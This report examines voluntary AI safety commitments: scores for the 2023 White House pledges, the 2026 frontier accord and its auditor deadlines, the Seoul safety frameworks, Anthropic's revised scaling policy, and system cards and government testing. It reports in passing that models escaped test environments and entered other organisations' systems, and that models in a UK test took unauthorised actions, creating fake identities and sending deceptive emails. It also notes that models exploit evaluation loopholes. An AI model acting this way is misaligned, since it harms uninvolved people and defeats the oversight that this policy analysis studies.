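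The paper gives two averages for protecting model weights, 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir's score. The table of individual scores shows Palantir with all three available points, which brings the total for all companies to 11 out of 48, or 22.9%. Without those points, the total would be eight, or 17%. The overall average of 53% includes them, so 22.9% is consistent with the rest of the scores. Ten companies therefore scored zero on this commitment, not 11 as the text states. Either average is the lowest of the eight commitments.

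### What a zero means

A company that scored zero may still have done something, because seven of the eight commitments could be kept without publishing evidence. A company might even have had a good reason not to publish, since a detailed description of how it guards its model weights could help a thief. Adobe's staff attacked the company's image generator, Firefly, to look for weaknesses, but Adobe got no point because it had not made clear which risks the staff had looked at.

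Other scores are too generous. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Public reporting is the exception, because companies promised to publish, so a company that published nothing did not keep its promise. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported their safety evaluations. This is probably the study's best evidence that companies neglected a promise, and it concerns the part of the pledge closest to risk assessment. The other 11 have a partial defence, because the pledge let companies withhold results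 on dangerous abilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

An earlier check by *MIT Technology Review* found a similar pattern. A year after the first signing, the magazine asked the seven original companies what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the answers, the companies had made progress on testing and watermarking but offered less evidence of sharing information and reporting to the public.

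### Why early signers scored higher

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

These comparisons are nearly the same, because all six members of the forum were among the first seven signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the September group. One company isn't enough to be sure, but its score makes it less likely that signing early itself explains the higher scores.

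Forum members scored higher partly because companies could earn two of the 30 points largely by being members. These points were for sharing information with other companies and for belonging to a body that shares information on risks, and all six members got both. Without those two questions, the gap between members and other companies shrinks only from 34 percentage points to about 30.

A better explanation is that the White House started with the leading companies. These companies train large models and publish long technical reports about them, so they had more to show. Wang and colleagues lean towards this view. They doubt that extra time explains the gap, because every company in both groups had at least 15 months before the scoring, and they suspect that the commitments suited the early signers' business better. Some later signatories hardly developed models, so a promise to guard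 model weights was barely relevant to them.

This selection problem also affected the studies of chemical plants and factories, and it limits what the scores can show about the pledge as a whole. Nobody scored the companies before July 2023. A company that scored 80% at the end of 2024 might have scored 75% the day before it signed, and then the promise would have changed very little. The scores are also two years old, and some companies may have published more or less since then.

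The researchers recommend that future commitments state what would count as keeping them, fit each company's role in the industry, and require public progress reports, perhaps after six months. In 2024 the Biden administration had already obtained commitments against AI-generated sexual images that gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different kinds of platform. Anthropic had also set up a web page that listed each of its commitments next to what it had done about them. The researchers praise the page as a model for other companies, although it is Anthropic's assessment of its own work.

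### The accord of September 2026

The second round of promises followed a series of accidents. During 2026, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed tests in which their models had also got out of the test environment, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). By then, some technology executives were calling for the industry to slow down.

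On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The White House also calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, "super intelligence" here is just Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The text takes up a single page, and the signatures fill another. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four commitments, which the accord calls layers. Each company is supposed to have:

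- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work
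- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This resembles the way large companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. The AI companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All but xAI had also signed in 2023. The other 11 companies from the first round were missing. Many of them do not train frontier models, so their absence matters little. But Microsoft and Amazon develop their own large models, and Stan's coverage indicates that neither signed.

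Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), two of the signatories, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed more satisfied and said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

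### Deadlines for hiring, but not for findings

The accord included no dates. Trump left the follow-up to a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force has no legal powers, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. At its first meeting, in October, it ordered a report on AI risks and asked one member to set up incident reporting, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

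On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. The White House published them that evening on the social network X.

| What each company has agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated plan for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
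| Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have the independent board committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Even with the dates, the accord was still "nonbinding", according to the news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

Even so, the dates are an improvement on the first round of promises in 2023, which nobody could check with a simple question. On 1 January a reporter can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a company without an answer will have missed a deadline it agreed to a month earlier.

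The deadlines cover preparations, however. A company can meet all three of the December ones by appointing some staff, signing a contract and announcing a plan, without testing any models. The order is also awkward, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have the minimum standards that an auditor might check. Stan reports no date for finishing an audit, so the board committee, which only aims to meet in January, could do so before the auditor has found anything.

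### Who may audit, and by what standard?

The most specific dispute about the accord concerns the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the deal has a "giant loophole", and the article raises the question of who audits the AI auditors. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which assesses companies' cybersecurity. It also sells accredited AI assurance, meaning an outside body has approved it to do such checks. The question is fair, but her argument should be read with care because a rule that only accredited firms may audit AI companies would probably bring Schellman business.

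The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers both a firm that checks a company's practices and one that tests its models, so a company can choose either. A firm that checks practices might be unable to tell whether a safety test was any good, while one that tests models might never check whether managers read the safety team's warnings.

Independence is also hard to secure because the company chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. An auditor who wants another contract has some reason to go easy on the client. Accreditation would help keep out incompetent auditors but would not remove that incentive. A public body could choose the auditors instead, or test the models itself. The government already has a scheme for early access to models with strong hacking abilities, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*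 (2026) describes it as voluntary, with no power to block a release.

The standard matters at least as much as the auditor. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If one company's controls require two weeks of tests on biological weapons before every release and another's require only an afternoon, both companies pass as long as they follow their own rules. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, had a similar weakness, which may be why outside certification did so little to reduce emissions.

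Common standards would deal with part of this. The companies have promised to work on some, and *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write them. The six companies would then have a large say in the rules their auditors apply. But they also know more than anyone about how their models fail, so a standard written without them could easily test the wrong things.

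### The case for the accord and the case against

The best argument for the accord is that no federal law existed to take its place. Trump opposes one, and Congress had not agreed on one by September. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, told reporters that technical progress had made earlier congressional proposals obsolete. A one-page promise took far less time than a statute would have, and the companies can change their controls as the models change. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president preferred working with the companies to regulating them. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, although it leaves other questions about frontier AI open.

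The accord also makes particular people responsible. If a model breaks into another company's computers in 2027, journalists and courts can ask what the board committee knew. Directors may care more about that than about another general promise to be careful. The text allows for the four commitments to become law later, and practices that companies have already tried might be easier to write into a statute.

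Critics reply that nothing happens to a company that breaks its word. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Trump told reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models. He said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misused the models, but he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead their customers.

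On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored security warnings and that its executives had pressed for faster testing, which did not help the case for self-policing. OpenAI had promised in 2023 to test its systems before release, and it had the highest score of all 16 companies. A good record of published evidence evidently does not guarantee careful testing when a company is in a hurry.

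Companies do have something to lose, but mostly because of existing laws. OpenAI faces a class action in California over its models' attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic warned investors before its stock market listing that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such claims could push a company to test more carefully whether or not it has signed anything. In December, members of Congress were also considering three bills that would let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The companies may therefore keep the accord partly to show that they don't need a law.

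The accord will probably get the six companies to set up the teams and committees it describes, because these are cheap and outsiders can easily ask about them. It is much less likely to get them to delay a release, because a delay costs a lot of money and the public might never learn that the safety team had asked for one.

### The two rounds compared

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
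| Signatories | 16 companies over a year | Six companies on one day |
| Content | Eight promises, from testing models to fighting climate change | Four layers of control within each company |
| Risks named | Biological, chemical, radiological and cyber threats, models that copy themselves, bias and others | Biological, chemical and cyber threats, and models that hack into other systems |
| Deadlines | None | Five, agreed two months after signing |
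| Checking | Outside experts help with testing, but nobody checks whether companies keep their promises | Each company hires an auditor, with no date for finishing |
| Public reporting | Promised, including safety evaluations | Not among the four commitments |

The 2026 accord is more precise about who has to act. It assigns work to a team, an auditor and a board committee, whereas the 2023 text mostly referred to "companies". It also fits its signatories better, since most of them train frontier models and none signed mainly as a user of other companies' technology. But the 2023 text was more precise about what to test for and called for outside experts in the testing itself, though neither text specifies a result that would stop a release.

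The 2026 accord asks for an outside opinion on each company's controls, which the 2023 commitments never did. But the auditor reports to the board, and the company has not promised to publish the findings. Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 commitments only because companies had put so much on their websites, some of it because they had promised to report publicly. Someone who tried to score the 2026 accord the same way could confirm that six companies had hired auditors, but might not be able to find out whether any of the companies had passed.

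## What came of the safety frameworks promised in Seoul?

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks from their frontier models. Their deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later, and by December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework. The White House commitments of 2023 had no deadline and came almost entirely from American companies, so the Seoul promise is a better test of whether a pledge can spread a practice across borders.

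### What the companies signed

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policies, reproduces the full text. A signatory's framework is supposed to explain:

- how the company assesses a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training
- the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, with examples and an account of how the company chose them
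- the safeguards that will keep risks below those thresholds
- what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway.

The last item includes the most demanding promise, which is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risks below the thresholds. Suppose a company has decided that its models must never enable a biology graduate to produce a dangerous pathogen. If tests show that a new model can do this, the company has to add filters until it can't. If the filters keep failing, the company has to shelve the model, which may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

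However, the text leaves the companies a lot of freedom. Each sets its own thresholds, with input from others, such as its home government. It may keep details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. It may also change its approach if it publicly explains why. The text names nobody to check whether companies comply.

The signatories in Seoul also affirmed eight existing practices, from red-teaming to helping with the world's greatest challenges. These match the eight White House commitments of 2023 in content and order, a clear sign that part of the text came from Washington. Nine of the 16 companies had already made those promises to the White House, and six of the other seven were based outside the United States.

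### Who kept the promise

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed policies of this kind in 2023 and keeps a list of them. The table sorts the 20 signatories by headquarters location, using the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* as of December 2025.

| Country | Signed | Published a framework | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection |
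| China | 3 | None | 01.AI, Minimax, Zhipu |
| South Korea | 2 | Naver | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | 1 | Cohere | None |
| France | 1 | None | Mistral |

Nine of the 11 American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries. The totals depend slightly on what counts as a framework. IBM published a summary of its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR does not count either as a framework for severe risks.

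The *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides a partial update, grading nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. Seven of the nine companies had signed in Seoul, and two of them, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had not published a framework almost 16 months after the deadline. The total therefore remained at 12 unless one of the other six late companies had since published.

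Even a simple count of published frameworks can be wrong. The Future of Life Institute's November table, *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), listed Z.ai's framework as published and partly implemented. That entry was probably a mistake, because METR's list contradicted it within weeks and the institute's own index did so the following summer.

METR does not record why the eight companies failed to publish, but the 2026 index offers clues about two of them. Its reviewers say that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI, and that Z.ai leaves the most extreme risks to government guidance. Z.ai also operates in China, which has its own safety pledge. Seventeen Chinese companies signed it in December 2024, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Some of the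 others might argue that they have nothing to report because the Seoul text applies only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, though Cohere and Naver, which are not leading developers either, published frameworks.

A company could also have a framework that the public can't see. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, under which companies with the most advanced models give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Sharing a framework only with that office would help the regulator but would not fulfil the promise made in Seoul to publish one.

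### Did the deadline make a difference?

The publication dates suggest that the Seoul promise led at least about half of the companies that published frameworks to do so. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released theirs before the summit, so they were promising something they had already done. Magic and Naver published in mid-2024. Bengio and colleagues report that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, and xAI released a draft.

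Clinical trial registrations similarly peaked around the medical journals' deadline. The main rival explanation, that companies were preparing for regulation, doesn't fit the dates very well, because the EU did not finish its code until July 2025 and California did not pass its law until September. But the EU was already drafting the code in February, so some companies may have had both the summit and regulation in mind. Some might also have published a framework that year without any summit.

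A company could meet the deadline by releasing a document of any quality, and missing the deadline had no obvious consequence. The UK government's page listing the signatories, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was last updated on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. That update added new signatories, so readers can't tell from the page who went on to keep the promise.

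### What the frameworks contain

The most detailed assessment of the 12 frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. They adapted principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. These four areas count equally towards the total score.

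The researchers scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, if it did not mention the subject, to 100%, if it met the highest possible standard. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first round of scoring, each covering different criteria, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

The table combines their totals with two findings from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which records whether each framework sets conditions for halting release or development.

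| Company | SaferAI score | Conditions for halting deployment? | Conditions for halting development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | No | Yes |
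| Naver | 10% | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No |

The median score was 18%. Only six of the 20 signatories had published a framework that set conditions for halting both development and deployment, the most demanding part of what they promised in Seoul.

No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of risk it had not already listed, and none reached 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. OpenAI's framework, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no maximum probability for such harm. Without that limit, outsiders can't tell whether the company's safeguards meet its own standard.

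### Could a company score 54%?

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. For example, suppose there are two equally important criteria. One company scores 80% and 10%, averaging 45%, and another scores 20% and 50%, averaging 35%. A company that copied the better practice on each criterion would score 80% and 50%, averaging 65%, which is higher than either.

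This is a useful reply to a company that calls a commitment unrealistic, because at least one competitor has already made it. The reply is most convincing on governance, where a company that copied the best practices would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of a chief risk officer, which a company can create without a scientific breakthrough.

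But the figure is weaker evidence of what companies can actually do. It shows that companies could write down each promise, which is much easier than keeping it. It doesn't show that any one company had the resources to keep them all at once, and a small developer such as Magic has far fewer staff than Google. The figure is also probably a little too high, because it combines the best of 12 scores on each of 65 criteria, and the best score is more likely than the others to reflect a generous judgement.

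The comparison with aviation and nuclear power is flawed because regulators in those industries can set a tolerable rate of failure from decades of accident records. AI catastrophes have no such record, so a precise number might be little more than a guess. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is aspirational and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The field's youth is a better excuse for low scores in risk analysis, where even the combined best practices reach only 39%, than in governance.

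The grades also depend on the scoring method. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B− in 2026, which sounds much better than SaferAI's 34%, although they drew on SaferAI's indicators. They were judging a later version and could weigh the indicators as they liked. SaferAI was also not entirely independent of the frameworks it scored. It had contributed to G42's, which came third, and Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, had led the work on which the criteria are based. The researchers disclose their work for G42 and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check it.

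The most basic limit, which the scoring of the White House commitments shared, is that published documents don't show what a company actually does. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card (also called a system card).

The Future of Life Institute tried to assess how far companies had implemented their frameworks, but it had to rely partly on the companies' own answers. In 2026 it listed Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. The previous November it had listed xAI's as substantially implemented, based on the company's survey answers, but xAI did not return the 2026 survey.

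### How Anthropic's promise came to depend on its rivals

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set stricter safeguards for each higher level of dangerous ability. In October 2024 the company rewrote much of it but kept its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

For a while the policy seems to have worked roughly as intended. Anthropic reports that having to comply pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025. But that same month, just as the accompanying security standard took effect, the company narrowed it so that it no longer required protecting the model from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued, perhaps rightly, that the main danger came from many users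 getting past the filters, not from a few employees who might steal the model.

The larger change came on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved the most demanding safeguards into the second group and no longer promised to pause whenever it lacked them.

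Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still commits the company to delays in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or greatly speed up AI progress.

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe. This lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
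- If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

Under its policy, if a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything. Nor does Anthropic commit to delaying in a close race with a careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners would be greatest. It says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

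### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic argues that the old promise could have made the world less safe. If one careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would no longer be able to do research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

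Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons in the blog post that accompanied the change. Tests were too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the same tests did not show that it was high. Studies in real laboratories took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. And one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards required at higher levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic says it could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

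The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and asks why any other company should make a commitment if Anthropic can't. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not give in to the Sirens. Such a promise is useful only if the company still keeps it when that becomes difficult.

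The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they explain why, and Anthropic complied by publishing its reasons and a list of changes. But the text also includes a promise not to develop or deploy an unacceptably dangerous model, with no exception for what rivals do. Anthropic's revised policy no longer contains that promise in full.

The episode also makes SaferAI's 54% weaker evidence of what is feasible. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, when the company had the highest total. Nine months later, Anthropic said that some of the policy's requirements might be impossible to meet without collective action.

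Other parts of the policy became stricter. Anthropic now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, have outsiders review it. In April 2026 the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, the power to request these reviews and approve the reviewers. These changes let outsiders learn more about what Anthropic does, although the company has promised less about its future conduct.

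Anthropic has since delayed training its next model, although it was not bound to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in November 2026, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. This is evidence against the view that the company will never let safety interfere with its plans. But it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave if safety required a long delay, because the company chose the timing and length of this one itself.

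### Other companies changed their promises too

OpenAI took competitors into account before Anthropic did. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers note that OpenAI's framework, last revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. They also conclude that Google DeepMind effectively dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta retreated from its own. Meta's earlier version, as quoted by METR, promised that if a model reached the critical threshold and the risk could not be reduced, "we will stop development".

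In 2025, these four companies, along with G42 and Microsoft, had the only six frameworks that set conditions for halting both deployment and development. The institute did not grade G42 or Microsoft.

xAI's draft framework set specific limits on dangerous abilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on hacking ability, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework, published in August, omitted those limits. The researchers found that companies had weakened several commitments without clearly explaining why, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a change was a sensible correction or a retreat from the commitment.

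Clauses about competitors create a further problem if several companies have them. Suppose three developers each promise a month of testing unless a rival does less. If one cuts its testing to two weeks, the other two may do the same without breaking any promise, and the first can then cite their cuts to justify another of its own. Such clauses could also make companies more careful if each had to match the most careful one, but Anthropic's version requires it to delay to match its relevant competitors only when all of them are careful.

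Some revisions weakened the frameworks, but others broadened them. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation and models it uses internally, and Meta added the risk of losing control of a model. The institute ranked Meta fourth overall in 2026, up from sixth, partly because its new framework describes threats in more detail.

### What happened when the summits changed direction

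The Seoul deadline relied on a series of summits that began in Britain in 2023 with a strong focus on safety. That focus had begun to shift by the time the companies' frameworks were due. At the Paris summit, US Vice President J. D. Vance tried to turn the discussion "from safety to opportunity", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The United States did not sign the summit's declaration.

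The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, attracted much broader support, with more than 80 countries signing its declaration, including the United States, China and Russia. Only one of its seven themes concerned secure and trustworthy AI, while the others included economic growth, wider access to AI resources, and training. The declaration endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures", but MeriTalk's account mentions no new deadline for companies and no review of the promises from Seoul.

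It would have been a natural occasion for one. Eight signatories were a year late, and the governments could easily have published a list of their names. Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment the same month. The change of subject probably did not cause that decision. Anthropic blamed competition and slow progress on regulation in general, though it also named a political shift towards competitiveness and growth as part of the problem.

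The leading companies nevertheless kept updating their frameworks. Google DeepMind and Meta issued new versions in April 2026. The Future of Life Institute links the recent updates to approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States, where some laws now require such frameworks. Mistral and Z.ai had only the summit deadline for publishing theirs, and it had passed without consequences.

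## Which AI assessment practices became common without a law?

Leading AI developers assessed their models in some ways for years before any law required it. Most publish a document about each major model, several let government specialists test models before release, and some companies hold a certificate for managing AI responsibly. Outsiders learn very different amounts from these practices. The company writes its own documentation, government testers see a lot but publish little, and a management certificate reveals almost nothing about any particular model.

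### From model cards to system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that developers attach a "model card" of a page or two to every machine-learning model they release. The card would state who built the model, what it was for, which uses the developers advised against, and how well it worked for different groups of people. One sample card described a program that detected smiles in photographs. When the program judged that someone was smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden.

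A model card for a small model takes little work to write, and Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, displays it on the model's main page. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 cards from the site. Developers usually described how they had trained the model but were much less likely to fill in the sections on its limitations and evaluation, which matter most for assessing risk.

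For frontier models, the model card grew into a long report, usually called a system card, that said more about what the model might do. OpenAI published one of about 60 pages with GPT-4 in March 2023, describing how more than 50 outside experts had tried to make the model misbehave. At the same time, companies began to publish less about how they made their models. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size and training data, citing competition and safety.

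AI developers commonly publish model or system cards, but some cards come late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the first version experimental, and published a card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI published its card for Grok 4 about six weeks after releasing the model. All three companies had promised governments that they would report on their models, and 60 British politicians later accused Google of breaking its promise. None of the three seems to have lost much business over late or missing cards.

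The excuses for not publishing a card had some merit. A company that releases a new version every few weeks can't easily write 100 pages about each one, and a minor update may add no new danger. But the company decides what counts as experimental or minor, and readers can't check that decision without the test results the card would have contained. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new model, so for them this part of the practice is no longer purely voluntary.

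### Are developers becoming more open?

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, run mainly by Stanford researchers, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering topics such as where the training data came from, what tests the developer ran and how people use the model. "Foundation model" is the researchers' term for a general model on which other products are built.

| Edition | Developers scored | Average score | Highest | Lowest |
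|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 | 14 |

The rise in 2024 came largely because the researchers changed their method and asked developers to submit reports about themselves. The average developer disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 indicators. Companies evidently had information that they were willing to publish but had not published until someone asked.

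The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers added new indicators and scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so part of the 18-point drop reflects different questions and a different group of companies. xAI tied with the image company Midjourney for the lowest score. The researchers still conclude that transparency deteriorated, especially about training data, computing power and the effects of models after release.

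IBM scored 95, although it never published the framework for severe risks it had promised in Seoul. A high score on the index therefore does not mean a company has assessed severe risks. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index scored in the middle, whereas forum members had done best when other researchers scored companies on their 2023 White House promises. The index's researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little from a high one.

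### What government testers get to see

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute had no legal right to access companies' models, and some companies were reluctant at first to give it access. In spring 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told *Politico* that AI companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction. He described the American AI safety institute as their principal contact.

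The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The institute, which belongs to the Commerce Department, has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The 2024 agreements continued in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

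Developers often give the center versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. With safeguards in place, a model may refuse to write an attack program that it is capable of writing. Testers who see only refusals learn how well the safeguards work, but not what an attacker who got past them could do. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from across the government can take part.

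Such tests carry their own risks. In July 2026 the British institute gave two models internet access and turned off key safeguards against hacking. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours and began building tighter network controls. The tests exposed behaviour that a more restricted test might have missed, but they also did some harm to people who had no part in them.

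Neither institute can delay a release under these arrangements. If testers find something alarming, they can tell the company and other officials, but the company decides what to do. Testers could also miss a dangerous ability before release. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations.

The public now sees less of the American tests. By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Rozen, Acharya and Shakil reported for Reuters that details of the May agreements had also disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

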